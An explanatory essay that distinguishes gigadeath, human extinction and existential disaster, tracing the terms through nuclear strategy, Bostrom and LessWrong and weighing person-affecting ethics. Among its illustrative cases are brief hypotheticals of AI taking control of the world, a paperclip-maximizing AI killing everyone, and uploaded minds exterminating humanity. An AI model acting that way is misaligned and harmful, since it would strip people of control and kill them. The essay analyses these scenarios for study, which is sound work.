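# Gigadeath, human extinction and existential disaster: three different kinds of catastrophe

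## What the three terms mean and where they came from

People often use the word "doom" for gigadeath, human extinction and existential disaster alike, and those who argue about the long-term future often switch between these meanings without noticing. In a gigadeath, billions of people die. Human extinction leaves no living humans. An existential disaster destroys a large fraction of the value the future could have had. The terms came from nuclear strategy, philosophy and speculation about future technology.

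Suppose two friends agree that doom is more likely than not before 2100. One expects a nuclear war and then a famine, with five billion dead and survivors who rebuild over the next few centuries. The other expects no war, but thinks AI systems will come to run the world and keep people fed and safe, and that no human will ever again influence anything important. Neither thinks the other's scenario will happen. The first would spend money on food stocks and arms control, which would do little to prevent the second's scenario.

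Real discussions go wrong in the same way. Nesov's *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, discusses the confusion over "P(doom)", the probability someone assigns to doom. Its readers still disagreed about the terms. One took doom to mean getting stuck in a bad state and used "existential" only for extinction. Another thought doom might include a catastrophe that killed a tenth of the population. A third had always taken P(doom) to mean the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

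### The definitions

On 29 March 2010, the LessWrong contributor steven0461 set out the separate meanings of the three terms in a short post, *Disambiguating Doom*. The post defines a gigadeath as an event in which billions of people die, or some number roughly comparable to the number alive. Under the second part of that definition, a plague that killed nearly everybody in 1300 would qualify, even though fewer than half a billion people lived on Earth then.

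Human extinction means that no humans survive. The post adds three variants, in which no human-like life, no intelligent life or no sentient life survives. "Sentient" means able to have experiences that feel good or bad. The post originally described these as "slightly" modified versions. A reader objected that they were vastly different, since sentient life could be very unlike humans and intelligent life could lack feeling. steven0461 answered that only one word changed from each version to the next, and removed "slightly".

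The reader had a point, as a few imagined worlds make clear. "Intelligent" in this table means capable of building something like a civilisation.

| What remains | No humans | No human-like life | No intelligent life | No sentient life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered descendants who think and feel much as people do | True | False | False | False |
| Deer, crows and mice | True | True | True | False |
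| Machines that plan and build but feel nothing | True | True | False | True |
| Bacteria | True | True | True | True |

All four worlds involve human extinction in the plain sense. Someone who mourns the species may consider them about equally bad, but someone who cares about experience will consider the machine world far worse than the world of the altered descendants. The rest of the discussion therefore uses "human extinction" only in the plain sense and names the broader versions where they matter.

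An existential disaster, in steven0461's definition, is the loss of a significant fraction, perhaps all, of the future's potential moral value. steven0461 credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". steven0461 treated the two definitions as equivalent, but they differ slightly. Bostrom's refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include successors who are not human, and "drastically" seems to set a higher threshold than "significant". Nesov gives the example of a humanity that keeps the Solar System for ever but loses the four billion galaxies it might have reached. He places this well within Bostrom's definition, though many people would not call it doom. One of his readers would reserve the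 term for losses above 99.999 per cent, because even one per cent of so large a potential would be an astonishingly good future.

Existential risk is the chance of an existential disaster, so "the probability of existential risk" strictly means the probability of a probability. People who use this common phrase nearly always mean the probability of the disaster.

*Disambiguating Doom* lists two further senses. In one, few observers ever exist. This sense is named after the Doomsday argument. According to that argument, we have no reason to think we were born unusually early among all humans, so the people still to come probably do not vastly outnumber those who have already lived. In the other sense, Earth never colonises the stars or does anything else visible from a distance, because it fails at the "Great Filter", the step that would stop almost every planet from producing a civilisation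 that others could see. Centauri Dreams (2013), a blog about interstellar exploration, reported that Bostrom hoped the Curiosity rover would find no life on Mars, because if life starts easily, the filter is more likely to lie ahead of us. A future with few observers, or one in which they never spread far, could still be good.

### From megadeath to existential risk

A megadeath is a million deaths. Nuclear planners were the first to need a unit this large for counting deaths. The word dates from the early 1950s, and popular accounts usually credit it to Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force.

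Kahn's argument was about how large a catastrophe nuclear war would be. By the late 1950s, according to a Hoover Institution page on his work, many people assumed that a nuclear war would wipe out humanity, a belief dramatised in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. But Kahn's *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959) reported a RAND study which concluded that an all-out war would be in some ways an unprecedented catastrophe, but a limited one. His *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960) treated genetic damage, postwar medicine and long-term recovery as problems that a planner could examine one at a time.

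Kahn's book of the same year, *On Thermonuclear War*, contains a table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states" that lists the number of dead and the years the economy would need to recover. The rows range from two million dead and one year to 160 million dead and a hundred years. The United States then had about 180 million inhabitants. Below the table, he asked whether the survivors would envy the dead.

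Every row of Kahn's table gives a recovery time, so the table has no place for a permanent loss. Kahn also guessed those times, more than twenty years before climate modellers proposed that smoke from burning cities could cool the planet.

A "gigadeath" is a billion deaths, or a thousand megadeaths. Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher in artificial intelligence, made the term central to *The Artilect War* (2005), in which he predicts a war later this century over whether to build machines of godlike intelligence. His "Cosmists" want to build them. His "Terrans" fear that the machines would exterminate humanity, and are ready to fight a war that kills billions to stop them from being built.

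Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* introduced the term and changed the question from how many people die to whether the loss is permanent. Bostrom sorted risks by reach and severity. Victims of an "endurable" disaster recover or find ways to cope, while a "terminal" one annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly. For a single person, his examples of a terminal outcome are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, so an outcome can be terminal even if the person survives. An existential risk is terminal in severity and global in reach, which means it threatens humanity as a whole.

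By that standard, Bostrom called even the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples", because none of them, including plagues and wars that killed tens of millions, had settled the long-term fate of the species. He thought that, apart from comets and asteroids, there had probably been no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century.

The word "existential" has caused confusion ever since, because it sounds as though it must mean a threat to existence. In *Classifying Extinction Risks*, a page for the Lifeboat Foundation, Anissimov summarises Bostrom's four classes of existential risk as "extinction risks", although by his own description mankind survives in one of them and only its further development fails. A reader of Nesov's post defended the narrower sense, arguing that when people call a war existential for a country, they mean that the country may cease to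 exist, not that its growth might slow down. That is a fair complaint about the name, but the broader concept still needs a name. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves points out that extinction is a useful concept but leaves out other outcomes that would be similarly bad.

### How large a global catastrophe is

A looser term, "global catastrophe", covers disasters that seriously harm people around the world. In their collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote that a disaster causing ten thousand deaths or ten billion dollars of damage would not qualify, while one causing ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage would. They deliberately left the threshold between those figures vague. In its 2016 report, the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, set a much higher threshold of about a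 tenth of the world's population dead, or a comparable impact. With more than eight billion people alive, that is over 800 million deaths, some eighty times the figure that Bostrom and Ćirković thought sufficient.

Some real events count as global catastrophes under one definition but not the other. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, under three per cent of the world's population. Bostrom and Ćirković would count it as a global catastrophe, but the Foundation would not. The Black Death meets both definitions. World population fell from about 450 million to between 350 and 375 million by 1400, according to one common estimate.

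Both thresholds measure damage, but a disaster is existential because of its permanence. Europe's population recovered from the Black Death in about 150 years, but the death toll would have put the plague in the same class even if the survivors had dwindled and never built another city. A world government that seized power with few deaths and could never fall would miss both thresholds on deaths, and would count only under a generous reading of "comparable impact".

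### Deaths over what period?

The first commenter on *Disambiguating Doom* quotes the definition of gigadeath and points out that it happened during the twentieth century. Several billion people did die between 1900 and 2000, most of them of ordinary causes. Today about 60 million people die each year, or a billion roughly every seventeen years. steven0461 had anticipated this point, listing ageing alongside nuclear war as an example of billions dying while humanity survives.

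Taken literally, therefore, gigadeath is certain in every modern century. The Foundation's threshold has the same weakness unless it comes with a time limit, since a tenth of the world's population dies in the ordinary course of about fourteen years. A useful claim includes a cause and a period, as in "a nuclear war and the famine after it kill two billion people within five years". The cause matters because a single disaster can kill slowly. Starvation after a war may kill more people than the explosions, and a one-month window would then miss most of the victims. In this report, "gigadeath" therefore means deaths from one event or a linked series of events, unless otherwise stated.

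A fall in population is also different from gigadeath, though another commenter read the term as a massive drop in world population within a short time. Ageing kills billions of people while the population grows, and low birth rates could shrink the population by billions without any early deaths.

How a catastrophe is classified can also depend on when the outcome is judged. *Levels of Doom*, a LessWrong comment on disempowerment and extinction, notes that the term "doom" leaves this date unclear. If people lost control of the world to AI systems in 2050 and died out in 2400, an observer in 2100 would record disempowerment without extinction, while one in 2500 would record extinction.

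### Why extinction needs the word "premature"

Human extinction is close to certain eventually. A commenter under the 2010 post made this point, citing the ultimate fate of the universe. In about a billion years, the brightening Sun will make Earth too hot for complex life. Descendants who had moved to other stars would have much longer, but those stars will burn out too. Asking whether humans will go extinct is therefore uninteresting unless the question includes a date.

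Forecasters deal with this by naming a year. Philosophers more often write "premature", as Bostrom did in 2013 when he revised his definition of existential risk to include the word, referring to the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. We call a person's death at twenty premature because we know roughly how long people live, but nobody knows the normal lifespan of a civilisation. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, so an end two million years from now would be late for a mammal species but very early compared with the life of the Sun.

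Writers on existential risk usually use a different measure, based on what humanity achieves before it ends. If people and their descendants flourished for a trillion years, did most of what was worth doing and then died out with the last stars, that would be human extinction but not an existential disaster. Deciding whether humans died out too soon requires a judgment about what they could still have achieved and how much that would have been worth, as well as the fact that none are alive.

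steven0461 remarked in a later comment that "P(doom)" can mean the probability that a bad outcome will happen or the probability that it is already inevitable. Someone may put the chance of catastrophe at 60 per cent and still think it very unlikely that humanity can no longer prevent it. steven0461 thinks speakers usually mean the probability that it will happen, but "we're doomed" suggests that it is already inevitable.

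## How each catastrophe can occur without the others

In this section, G stands for gigadeath, X for premature human extinction and E for existential disaster. Extinction is premature if humans disappear while Earth or some other home could still support them. Each catastrophe can happen or not, which makes eight combinations, and every combination has at least one coherent case. In the table below, the nuclear war, dystopia, successor species and paperclip cases come from *Disambiguating Doom*.

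| G | X | E | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The 1918 influenza |
| Yes | No | No | A nuclear war followed by full recovery |
| No | Yes | No | Humans gradually become another kind of being, which flourishes |
| No | No | Yes | A permanent dystopia |
| Yes | Yes | No | A plague kills everyone, and another intelligent species builds something as good |
| Yes | No | Yes | A war leaves survivors at subsistence for ever |
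| No | Yes | Yes | Universal infertility, with nobody after |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An AI turns the galaxy into paperclips |

One event entails another only if it cannot happen without the other. The nuclear war with full recovery is G without X or E, so G entails neither. The gradual change of species is X without G or E, and the dystopia is E without G or X. These three cases are enough to show that none of the events entails another by definition. The rows with two events also show that no pair entails the third. For example, if billions have died and no humans remain, it does not follow that the future has lost its value.

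A case needs only to be free of contradiction to do this. A civilisation of cockroaches may be wildly improbable, but it would still refute the claim that extinction is an existential disaster by definition. The table therefore does not show how likely each row is. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a post that sorts example scenarios into overlapping circles, includes a warning that the sizes of the areas do not represent likelihoods.

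The table also does not show that the events are independent, meaning that learning that one had happened would not change the probability of the others. Independence is hard to believe of G and X, since a disaster that has killed seven billion people has come much closer to killing everybody. The preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and cautions against multiplying the chances of avoiding each to get the chance of avoiding all three. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of happening. Multiplying, which assumes independence, gives about a 73 per cent chance of avoiding them all. The true figure would be 90 per cent if the three always came together, and 70 per cent if they never overlapped.

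### Cases in which humans survive

The 1918 influenza killed far fewer than a billion people. The graph of world population in Bostrom (2012), *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, shows at most a faint slowing of growth from the pandemic and the two world wars.

The influenza pandemic's "no" under E assumes that it did not push history onto a much worse course, which is hard to know. Greaves points out that even helping someone across a road affects which people are later born, and so could lead, through a long chain of accidents, to a permanent dictatorship a century later. The pandemic changed far more lives. If an existential disaster is any event that in fact brings about the loss, the influenza may yet turn out to have been one. Greaves finds this way of talking a little strange, though perhaps correct. It gives nobody a reason to stop helping people across roads, because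 refusing to help could just as easily have the same result.

A nuclear war could kill billions of people without ever reaching the last remote communities. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) treats how a disaster reaches global scale and how it reaches everyone as separate stages. The case of nuclear war with full recovery also assumes that the survivors regain nearly everything the future could have held. A delay need not reduce that future much. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a thousand years of rebuilding takes up a millionth of the time. But full recovery requires more than restoring population and factories. If the survivors rebuilt the cities under a cruel government that nobody could ever remove, the war would have led to an existential disaster.

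A war that leaves survivors at subsistence for ever may begin in the same way. In Greaves's version, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence, and advanced technology never returns. This scenario depends on the collapse being permanent. Bostrom thinks one might expect even a wholly collapsed civilisation to rebuild eventually, so anyone who predicts otherwise has to explain what would prevent it. He also describes an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, which is even harder to explain because its cause must be strong enough to bring down civilisation, too weak to kill everyone, and able to strike again each time people rebuild, however different the circumstances.

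Permanence is also hard to observe. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. A historian living in a farming village a thousand years after the war could not tell which of the two cases she was in. How likely recovery would be is an empirical question, and neither case depends on the answer.

A permanent dystopia can be an existential disaster without mass death. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a totalitarian regime that takes control of Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion, with no chance of escape. If it came to power through a quiet coup, the death toll might be small. The example assumes that the regime is permanent and that life under it is worth far less than the future it replaced.

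The people living in such a world might not object to it. The philosopher Toby Ord calls a world that most of its inhabitants favour a "desired dystopia". His examples, which the post on Venn diagrams quotes, include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion and one that never recognises some serious injustice. Greaves imagines a population that does object and keeps planning to overthrow its dictators, while only the inner circle knows that the regime's technology has made this impossible. An existential disaster can therefore happen without its victims ever finding out, whereas nobody could overlook billions of deaths.

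In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example, the regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies. The case starts as E alone and, if billions are still alive when the volcano erupts, ends as all three. Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to call the takeover the existential catastrophe, because most of the damage had already happened by the time of the eruption. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a passage in which Ord treats climate change in a similar way. He says that if our actions now make a later disaster almost certain, the catastrophe may be happening now, long before the deaths.

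### Cases in which humans die out

A species can go extinct without anyone dying early. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) supposes that natural selection turns humans, over millions of years, into a cleverer, wiser and more altruistic species called *Gedanken experimentus*. No generation notices a catastrophe, but by the end there are no *Homo sapiens*. Torres calls this the problem of good extinction, because anyone who equates existential risk with human extinction has to count this good outcome as an existential risk.

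Bostrom agrees that descendants who could no longer interbreed with present-day humans need not be a catastrophe, and adds that permanently preventing such a change might be one. The case assumes that the descendants have changed enough to stop being human but still have whatever made a human future worth having. The change need not take millions of years. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) describes genetic engineering that produces a new species within one or two generations, after which the remaining *Homo sapiens* die out. This is still human extinction without the other two catastrophes, provided nobody hastens their deaths.

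If a plague kills everyone, the future can still be valuable only if someone other than humans makes it so. steven0461 suggested cockroaches, or alien colonists like the Klingons of *Star Trek*. Bostrom allows that a new intelligent species might evolve before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, but he considers this far from certain, and even less likely if the disaster also killed the great apes. Such a species might also lack the qualities that we have reason to value. The case assumes that successors appear and have those qualities.

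Torres's 2015 article describes a version with no long wait. Engineers copy a human mind into a computer for the first time, and the mind is a religious extremist's. It makes many copies of itself, which improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people. They kill every human, spread through space and live happily from then on. Torres calls this the problem of bad extinction. If existential risk means a threat to the potential of intelligent life from Earth, the massacre does not qualify, because the copies are intelligent life from Earth and they are flourishing. Torres regards that as a fault in the definition. Another response is to keep the definition and say that the massacre was an atrocity of a different kind.

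Universal infertility is the reverse of the plague case, because nobody dies early but no new people are born. If births stopped today, the last person would die in about 120 years. Billions of people would die in that time, but of ordinary causes, so this is not a gigadeath. This assumes that an ageing population could still grow food and look after its sick without young workers. If it could not, billions might die early, and the case would be all three kinds of catastrophe. The case also assumes that nobody finds a remedy. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the loss of the ability to reproduce from completed extinction because the people still alive might find a technical solution.

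In another of Ord's desired dystopias, people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are. This case belongs with the infertility case because no humans remain. Torres's 2023 article illustrates the loss with a world where everyone does science, writes poetry and goes to bars exactly as we do, but nobody experiences anything. That world has no value if value requires experience.

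In the paperclip case, someone gives a very capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It kills everyone because it can use the atoms in their bodies, not because it hates them. The "yes" under E depends on the assumption that neither the paperclips nor the AI's existence is worth much. If the AI took immense pleasure in its work, people who count all happiness equally would have to reconsider that answer.

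### The end of all sentient life

A fourth event, S, is the extinction of all sentient life. Living humans are sentient, apart from people who have permanently lost consciousness, so sentient life cannot end while ordinary humans remain. S therefore entails X, but X does not entail S, because other animals could outlive us. Of the sixteen combinations of four events, this entailment rules out the four in which S happens without X, leaving twelve.

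The clearest case of S is a physics disaster that spreads at almost the speed of light. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a region of it dropped to a lower one, the change could spread outwards at that speed and destroy every atom in its path, and no warning could arrive ahead of it. Bostrom remarks that such a change might have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach us at any moment. Galaxies that the expansion of the universe is carrying out of reach would escape, so "all sentient life" here means only the sentient life in the disaster's path. The paperclip case is less clear because the AI, which would survive, might itself be sentient or might run simulations that contain sentient beings, whereas the physics disaster would leave no AI behind.

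The end of sentient life (S) may not entail existential catastrophe (E). In a footnote, Greaves describes a case in which a non-sentient AI takes over and humanity dies out, but the AI later creates large numbers of beings with very good lives. Greaves says that this need not be an existential catastrophe. If we add that the animals died too, then sentient life ended and later began again, and most of the future's value may not have been lost. S entails E only if we also assume that sentient life never returns and that nothing has value without it. Many people would accept the second assumption, but it is a claim about ethics. Greaves leaves room for exceptions by allowing that a large enough loss of some value other than welfare could also count as existential.

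### Cases that move when a definition changes

Other writers define the three events differently, and their definitions put some of the cases in different rows.

| Change of definition | Case | Old row | New row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from ageing count towards G | Universal infertility | X and E | All three |
| Altered descendants count as human | Gradual change of species | X alone | None |
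| Every successor counts as human | Paperclip galaxy | All three | G and E |
| E means the loss of humanity's own potential | Plague, then a new species | G and X | All three |
| E means the loss of at least half the expected value | War with an unlikely recovery | G alone | G and E |
| E means the loss of the best future still possible | Dystopia with a slim chance of escape | E alone | None |

Counting deaths from ageing would affect far more than the infertility case. Gigadeath would then happen in every modern century, so no case would fit any row with a "no" under G. Torres's 2015 article explains that ageing is hard to classify because it kills every individual everywhere without ending the population.

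Whether successors count as human affects X. Torres's 2023 article distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears for good, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. In "normative" extinction there are successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. The paperclip AI is a successor, so Torres classes the result as terminal and normative but not final. Counting every successor as human would imply that humanity survives in the paperclip galaxy, which is a good reason to count only some of them. The post on Venn diagrams defines extinction to exclude replacement by descendants we would be happy to see take over, because this might not be an existential catastrophe. But that definition also removes the gradual change of species from X. If a writer uses it and then reports that extinction is always an existential catastrophe,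 the conclusion follows mostly from the definition.

Whether an extinction is also an existential disaster (E) depends on whose potential matters. Ord includes in "humanity" any new moral agents that we somehow give rise to, which would exclude a species that evolved on its own after the plague. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* therefore treats the destruction of our potential as an existential catastrophe even if unrelated beings later do just as well, and accepts the odd consequence that such a catastrophe might, in theory, not be bad at all. Bostrom also counts every premature extinction of humanity as existential, though he admits that some theories of value would make a few of them relatively benign.

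Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities. If a free future is worth 100 and life under a dictatorship is worth 0, a takeover that leaves a 1 per cent chance of complete escape cuts expected value from 100 to 1. The takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe even if people later escape. If that chance disappears instead, a second existential catastrophe occurs, because expected value falls from 1 to 0.

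The same definition can count a war as an existential disaster even if humanity fully recovers. If the survivors had only a one-in-three chance of recovering, and failure would have left a future worth nothing, the war destroyed two-thirds of expected value when it happened. Greaves thinks either 50 or 90 per cent would be a reasonable threshold for a "large fraction". The war was an existential disaster under the 50 per cent threshold but not under the 90 per cent one.

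If potential is instead defined as the best future still possible, the dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape destroys none of it, because the best future remains open. Greaves objects that under this definition, taken literally, hardly anything would count as an existential catastrophe, since even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom.

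People who agree about the facts can still classify a case differently because of their ethical views. Torres's 2015 article mentions the anarcho-primitivist, who may think that life reaches its full potential when people return to hunting and gathering. Such a person could classify the war whose survivors forage forever as G alone. Similarly, someone who thinks it is no loss if future people are never born would classify universal infertility as X alone, rather than as both X and E.

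## The view that catastrophes are bad because of the people they kill

Anyone who thinks it is no loss if future people are never born probably holds some version of person-affecting ethics. These theories hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. On this view, a war is bad because it is bad for the people it kills, injures and bereaves. If some of the victims' great-grandchildren never exist as a result, that is no further harm, because there is no one for it to happen to. In the abstract of a paper announced by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton reports the popular form of this idea: "we have reason to make people happy, not to make happy people".

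On this view, a catastrophe is bad because of the harm to each victim, chiefly the suffering and the lost years of life. The number of dead is only a rough guide to how bad it is. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and early, even if humanity survives. At today's rate, another thousand years of human history would include 60 billion deaths, while a disaster that killed everyone tomorrow would cause eight billion, so someone who only wanted fewer deaths would have to prefer the disaster.

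Even the harm of losing years of life is disputed. Epicurus held that death is nothing to the person who dies, because by then that person no longer exists. If he was right, an instant and painless killing of everyone would harm nobody. Anyone who condemns that killing on person-affecting grounds has to reject his argument, although it looks much like the argument about people who are never born. The usual answer is that the victims did exist, and their lives would have gone better if they had continued.

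Miserable lives are a bigger problem for this view. Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who would know nothing but agony, even though that child would not otherwise exist. But if miserable lives count against creating people and happy lives never count in favour, extinction looks better than any future with a few miserable people in it. A defender can let the happy lives offset the miserable ones, but that gives future happiness some weight and makes it harder to insist that its absence is no loss.

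### Whether extinction wrongs anybody

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar position through contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why causing human extinction might be wrong. It would stop millions of people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would bring pain or early death to people now alive, and it would cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two, because under contractualism people can object only on their own behalf. If humanity could end without harming any living person against their will, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it.

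Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that contractualists of this kind could still give weight to people who might exist. Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick, whom they criticize, both assume that such people have no claim to be brought into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek think this assumption needs a separate argument. If they are right, contractualists can weigh complaints once they know who is entitled to complain, but they can't rely on contractualism itself to exclude possible people.

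In *On becoming extinct*, James Lenman (2002) argues that, from an impersonal point of view, it does not matter when humanity disappears. Some generation has to be the last, and a delay changes which one. He still thinks people can reasonably care about the timing for local and personal reasons, because they want successors who will think about them and their work. Cholbi takes Lenman to mean that we can think extinction is bad only from a "generation-centered perspective". This gives a person-affecting theorist some reason to regret even a painless end, since it would disappoint people who are alive to see it coming. The amount of regret depends on how many of those people mind and how strongly.

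Torres has named the two sides of the dispute over whether being extinct is bad in itself, apart from the process of going extinct. An "equivalence view" is that extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. A "further-loss view" is that extinction is also bad because of what is lost once humanity is gone, whether that is future happiness, unfinished science or art that nobody will see. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

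Despite its name, an equivalence view can treat some extinctions as much worse than others. A plague that killed everyone in agony would be the worst catastrophe possible, while extinction might not be bad at all if everyone freely chose to have no children. The view can also treat the last deaths as worse than earlier ones. Torres suggests that people who knew everyone was about to die would suffer a despair that ordinary disasters do not cause, because they could not be consoled by the thought that the world would go on. Mary Shelley imagined something like this in *The Last Man*, her novel about the sole survivor of a pandemic. On an equivalence view, that despair would make extinction worse only because living people would feel it.

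### Parfit's three outcomes

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known test of the view. Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent. Each is worse than the one before, and he asks whether the greater difference is between peace and the first war or between the two wars.

Parfit expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war as the greater one, and later experiments confirmed this. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. If one per cent of humanity survives, nearly all of civilised history may still be ahead, but the larger war would prevent that future.

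With eight billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills another 80 million. A person-affecting theorist who counts each death equally will therefore say that the difference between peace and the smaller war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. On this view, the last 80 million deaths are a horror on the scale of the Second World War, but no worse than any other 80 million, and the billion empty years afterwards are bad for nobody, because nobody is alive. The theorist might even think the difference between the two wars is smaller than this, since the smaller war leaves survivors who are hungry, ill and grieving, and the larger war leaves none.

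Parfit's verdict would hold even if humanity lasted much less than a billion years. If each person who would have descended from the survivors counts as much as a person killed in the war, the second difference exceeds the first once those descendants number more than 7.84 billion, roughly one generation at today's population. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether such people count, and much less about how long humanity would last.

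### Expected deaths and the particle collider

One can apply the view to an uncertain disaster by multiplying its probability by the number of people it would kill. The physicist Adrian Kent did this for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Before the collider started up, physicists considered whether its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed Earth. They had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. They used the survival of the Moon and the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate upper limits on the chance of disaster during the collider's ten-year run.

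One group called its main limit, about one in 50 million, "safe and stringent". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied it by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that no government would have authorised a collider certain to kill 120 people. The table shows the same calculation for two of the other group's limits, and then repeats it with Kent's rough estimate of 10¹⁷ future lives, which assumes a population of ten billion, each living a hundred years, for the next billion years.

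| Upper limit on the chance of disaster | Expected deaths among the living | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 | 1 trillion |
| 1 in 50 million | 120 | 2 billion |
| 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 | 2 million |

These figures are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk may be zero. He argues that anyone who relies on a limit alone, without the theoretical arguments, must be willing to accept a risk of that size.

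Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the question at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent is scathing about this, but some person-affecting theorists would also refuse to multiply. Scanlon's contractualism compares individuals' complaints one at a time. Each person's chance of dying was at most one in 50 million, which Kent compares to a typical American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. On that theory, six billion small complaints need not add up to a large one, so only person-affecting theorists who are willing to add harms together can use the multiplication.

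For people who do add up lives lost, Kent derived a limit on risk from existing policy. Under British rules on nuclear waste, an accident that would kill about five people could have a yearly chance of at most one in a million. The same tolerance applied to the deaths of six billion people gives a yearly limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion. Counting future lives makes the loss about ten million times greater, which lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

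The Brookhaven limit fails both standards. One in 50 million over ten years is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, two million times what Kent would allow even if only living people counted. An experiment with a yearly risk of 10⁻¹⁸ would be a thousand times safer than the first standard requires but ten thousand times too dangerous for the second. Whether readers accept the stricter limit depends on their answer to Parfit's question. Kent says that those who do not think killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone will reject it.

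Compromise between the two views is difficult. If a future life counted for only a ten-millionth as much as a present one, 10¹⁷ future lives would still weigh as much as ten billion living people. A person-affecting theorist therefore has to give possible people no weight, or almost none, unless there is another reason to doubt that so many will ever live. Kent calls his estimate crude. He also accepts that an experiment might lead to discoveries that save or enable many future lives, so counting future people can add to the benefits as well as the harms.

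### Extinction risk and impatience

A selfish person has no reason to distinguish a risk of dying alone from an equal risk of dying along with everyone else. In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) model what changes when people care about their descendants. In each period, humanity goes extinct with probability *M*. If it survives, each individual dies with probability *m*. A selfish person is alive in the next period with probability (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), and so multiplies the value of a benefit in that period by this number, which economists call a discount factor. A lower discount factor means more impatience.

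For people who care about a whole family line, births can make up for individual deaths. If they do so exactly, *m* drops out and the discount factor is 1 − *M*. Growiec and Prettner describe this as a hedge against mortality, and extinction is the one risk it cannot cover. They also consider natural selection, under which the hedge is only partial because a child carries about half of a parent's genes.

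If the yearly chance of extinction is one per cent, someone who cares fully about the family line will value a benefit due in 50 years at 61 per cent of the same benefit today. If the chance rises to two per cent, the value falls to 36 per cent. A similar rise in individual mortality would not change the value, provided births kept pace. Growiec and Prettner conclude that, paradoxically, people who come to believe in a higher extinction risk will be less willing to invest for the long term, including in preventing extinction.

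The paradox has one exception, which is when people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. This exception is large, since hardly anyone would pay for a measure against extinction without believing that it might work. The paradox seems most likely to hold where protection would arrive late or people doubt that it will come at all. The result is also purely theoretical, with no data on whether people become more impatient when they learn of extinction risks.

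The model is not person-affecting, because the family's welfare includes that of members who are not yet born. A person-affecting theorist could still use the idea that parents alive today want their line to continue and that extinction would frustrate that wish, much as Lenman's account suggests.

### What follows for gigadeath and extinction

If only harm to living people counts, a gigadeath that kills nearly everyone is almost as bad as an extinction in which everyone is killed. This affects which risks deserve attention first. A ten per cent chance of a war that kills four billion people has an expected death toll of 400 million. A one per cent chance of a plague that kills all eight billion has an expected toll of 80 million. Someone who counts only deaths will put the war first, while someone who also counts future people will usually put the plague first.

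Extinction by free choice is a very different case. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. The philosopher Jan Narveson, who holds a person-affecting form of utilitarianism, sees nothing bad in it and concludes that we have no duty to keep the species going. But almost any real case would fall short of his conditions, because it would harm people who exist. Somebody would want children and be pressured not to have them, and the last people would grow old with nobody young to look after them.

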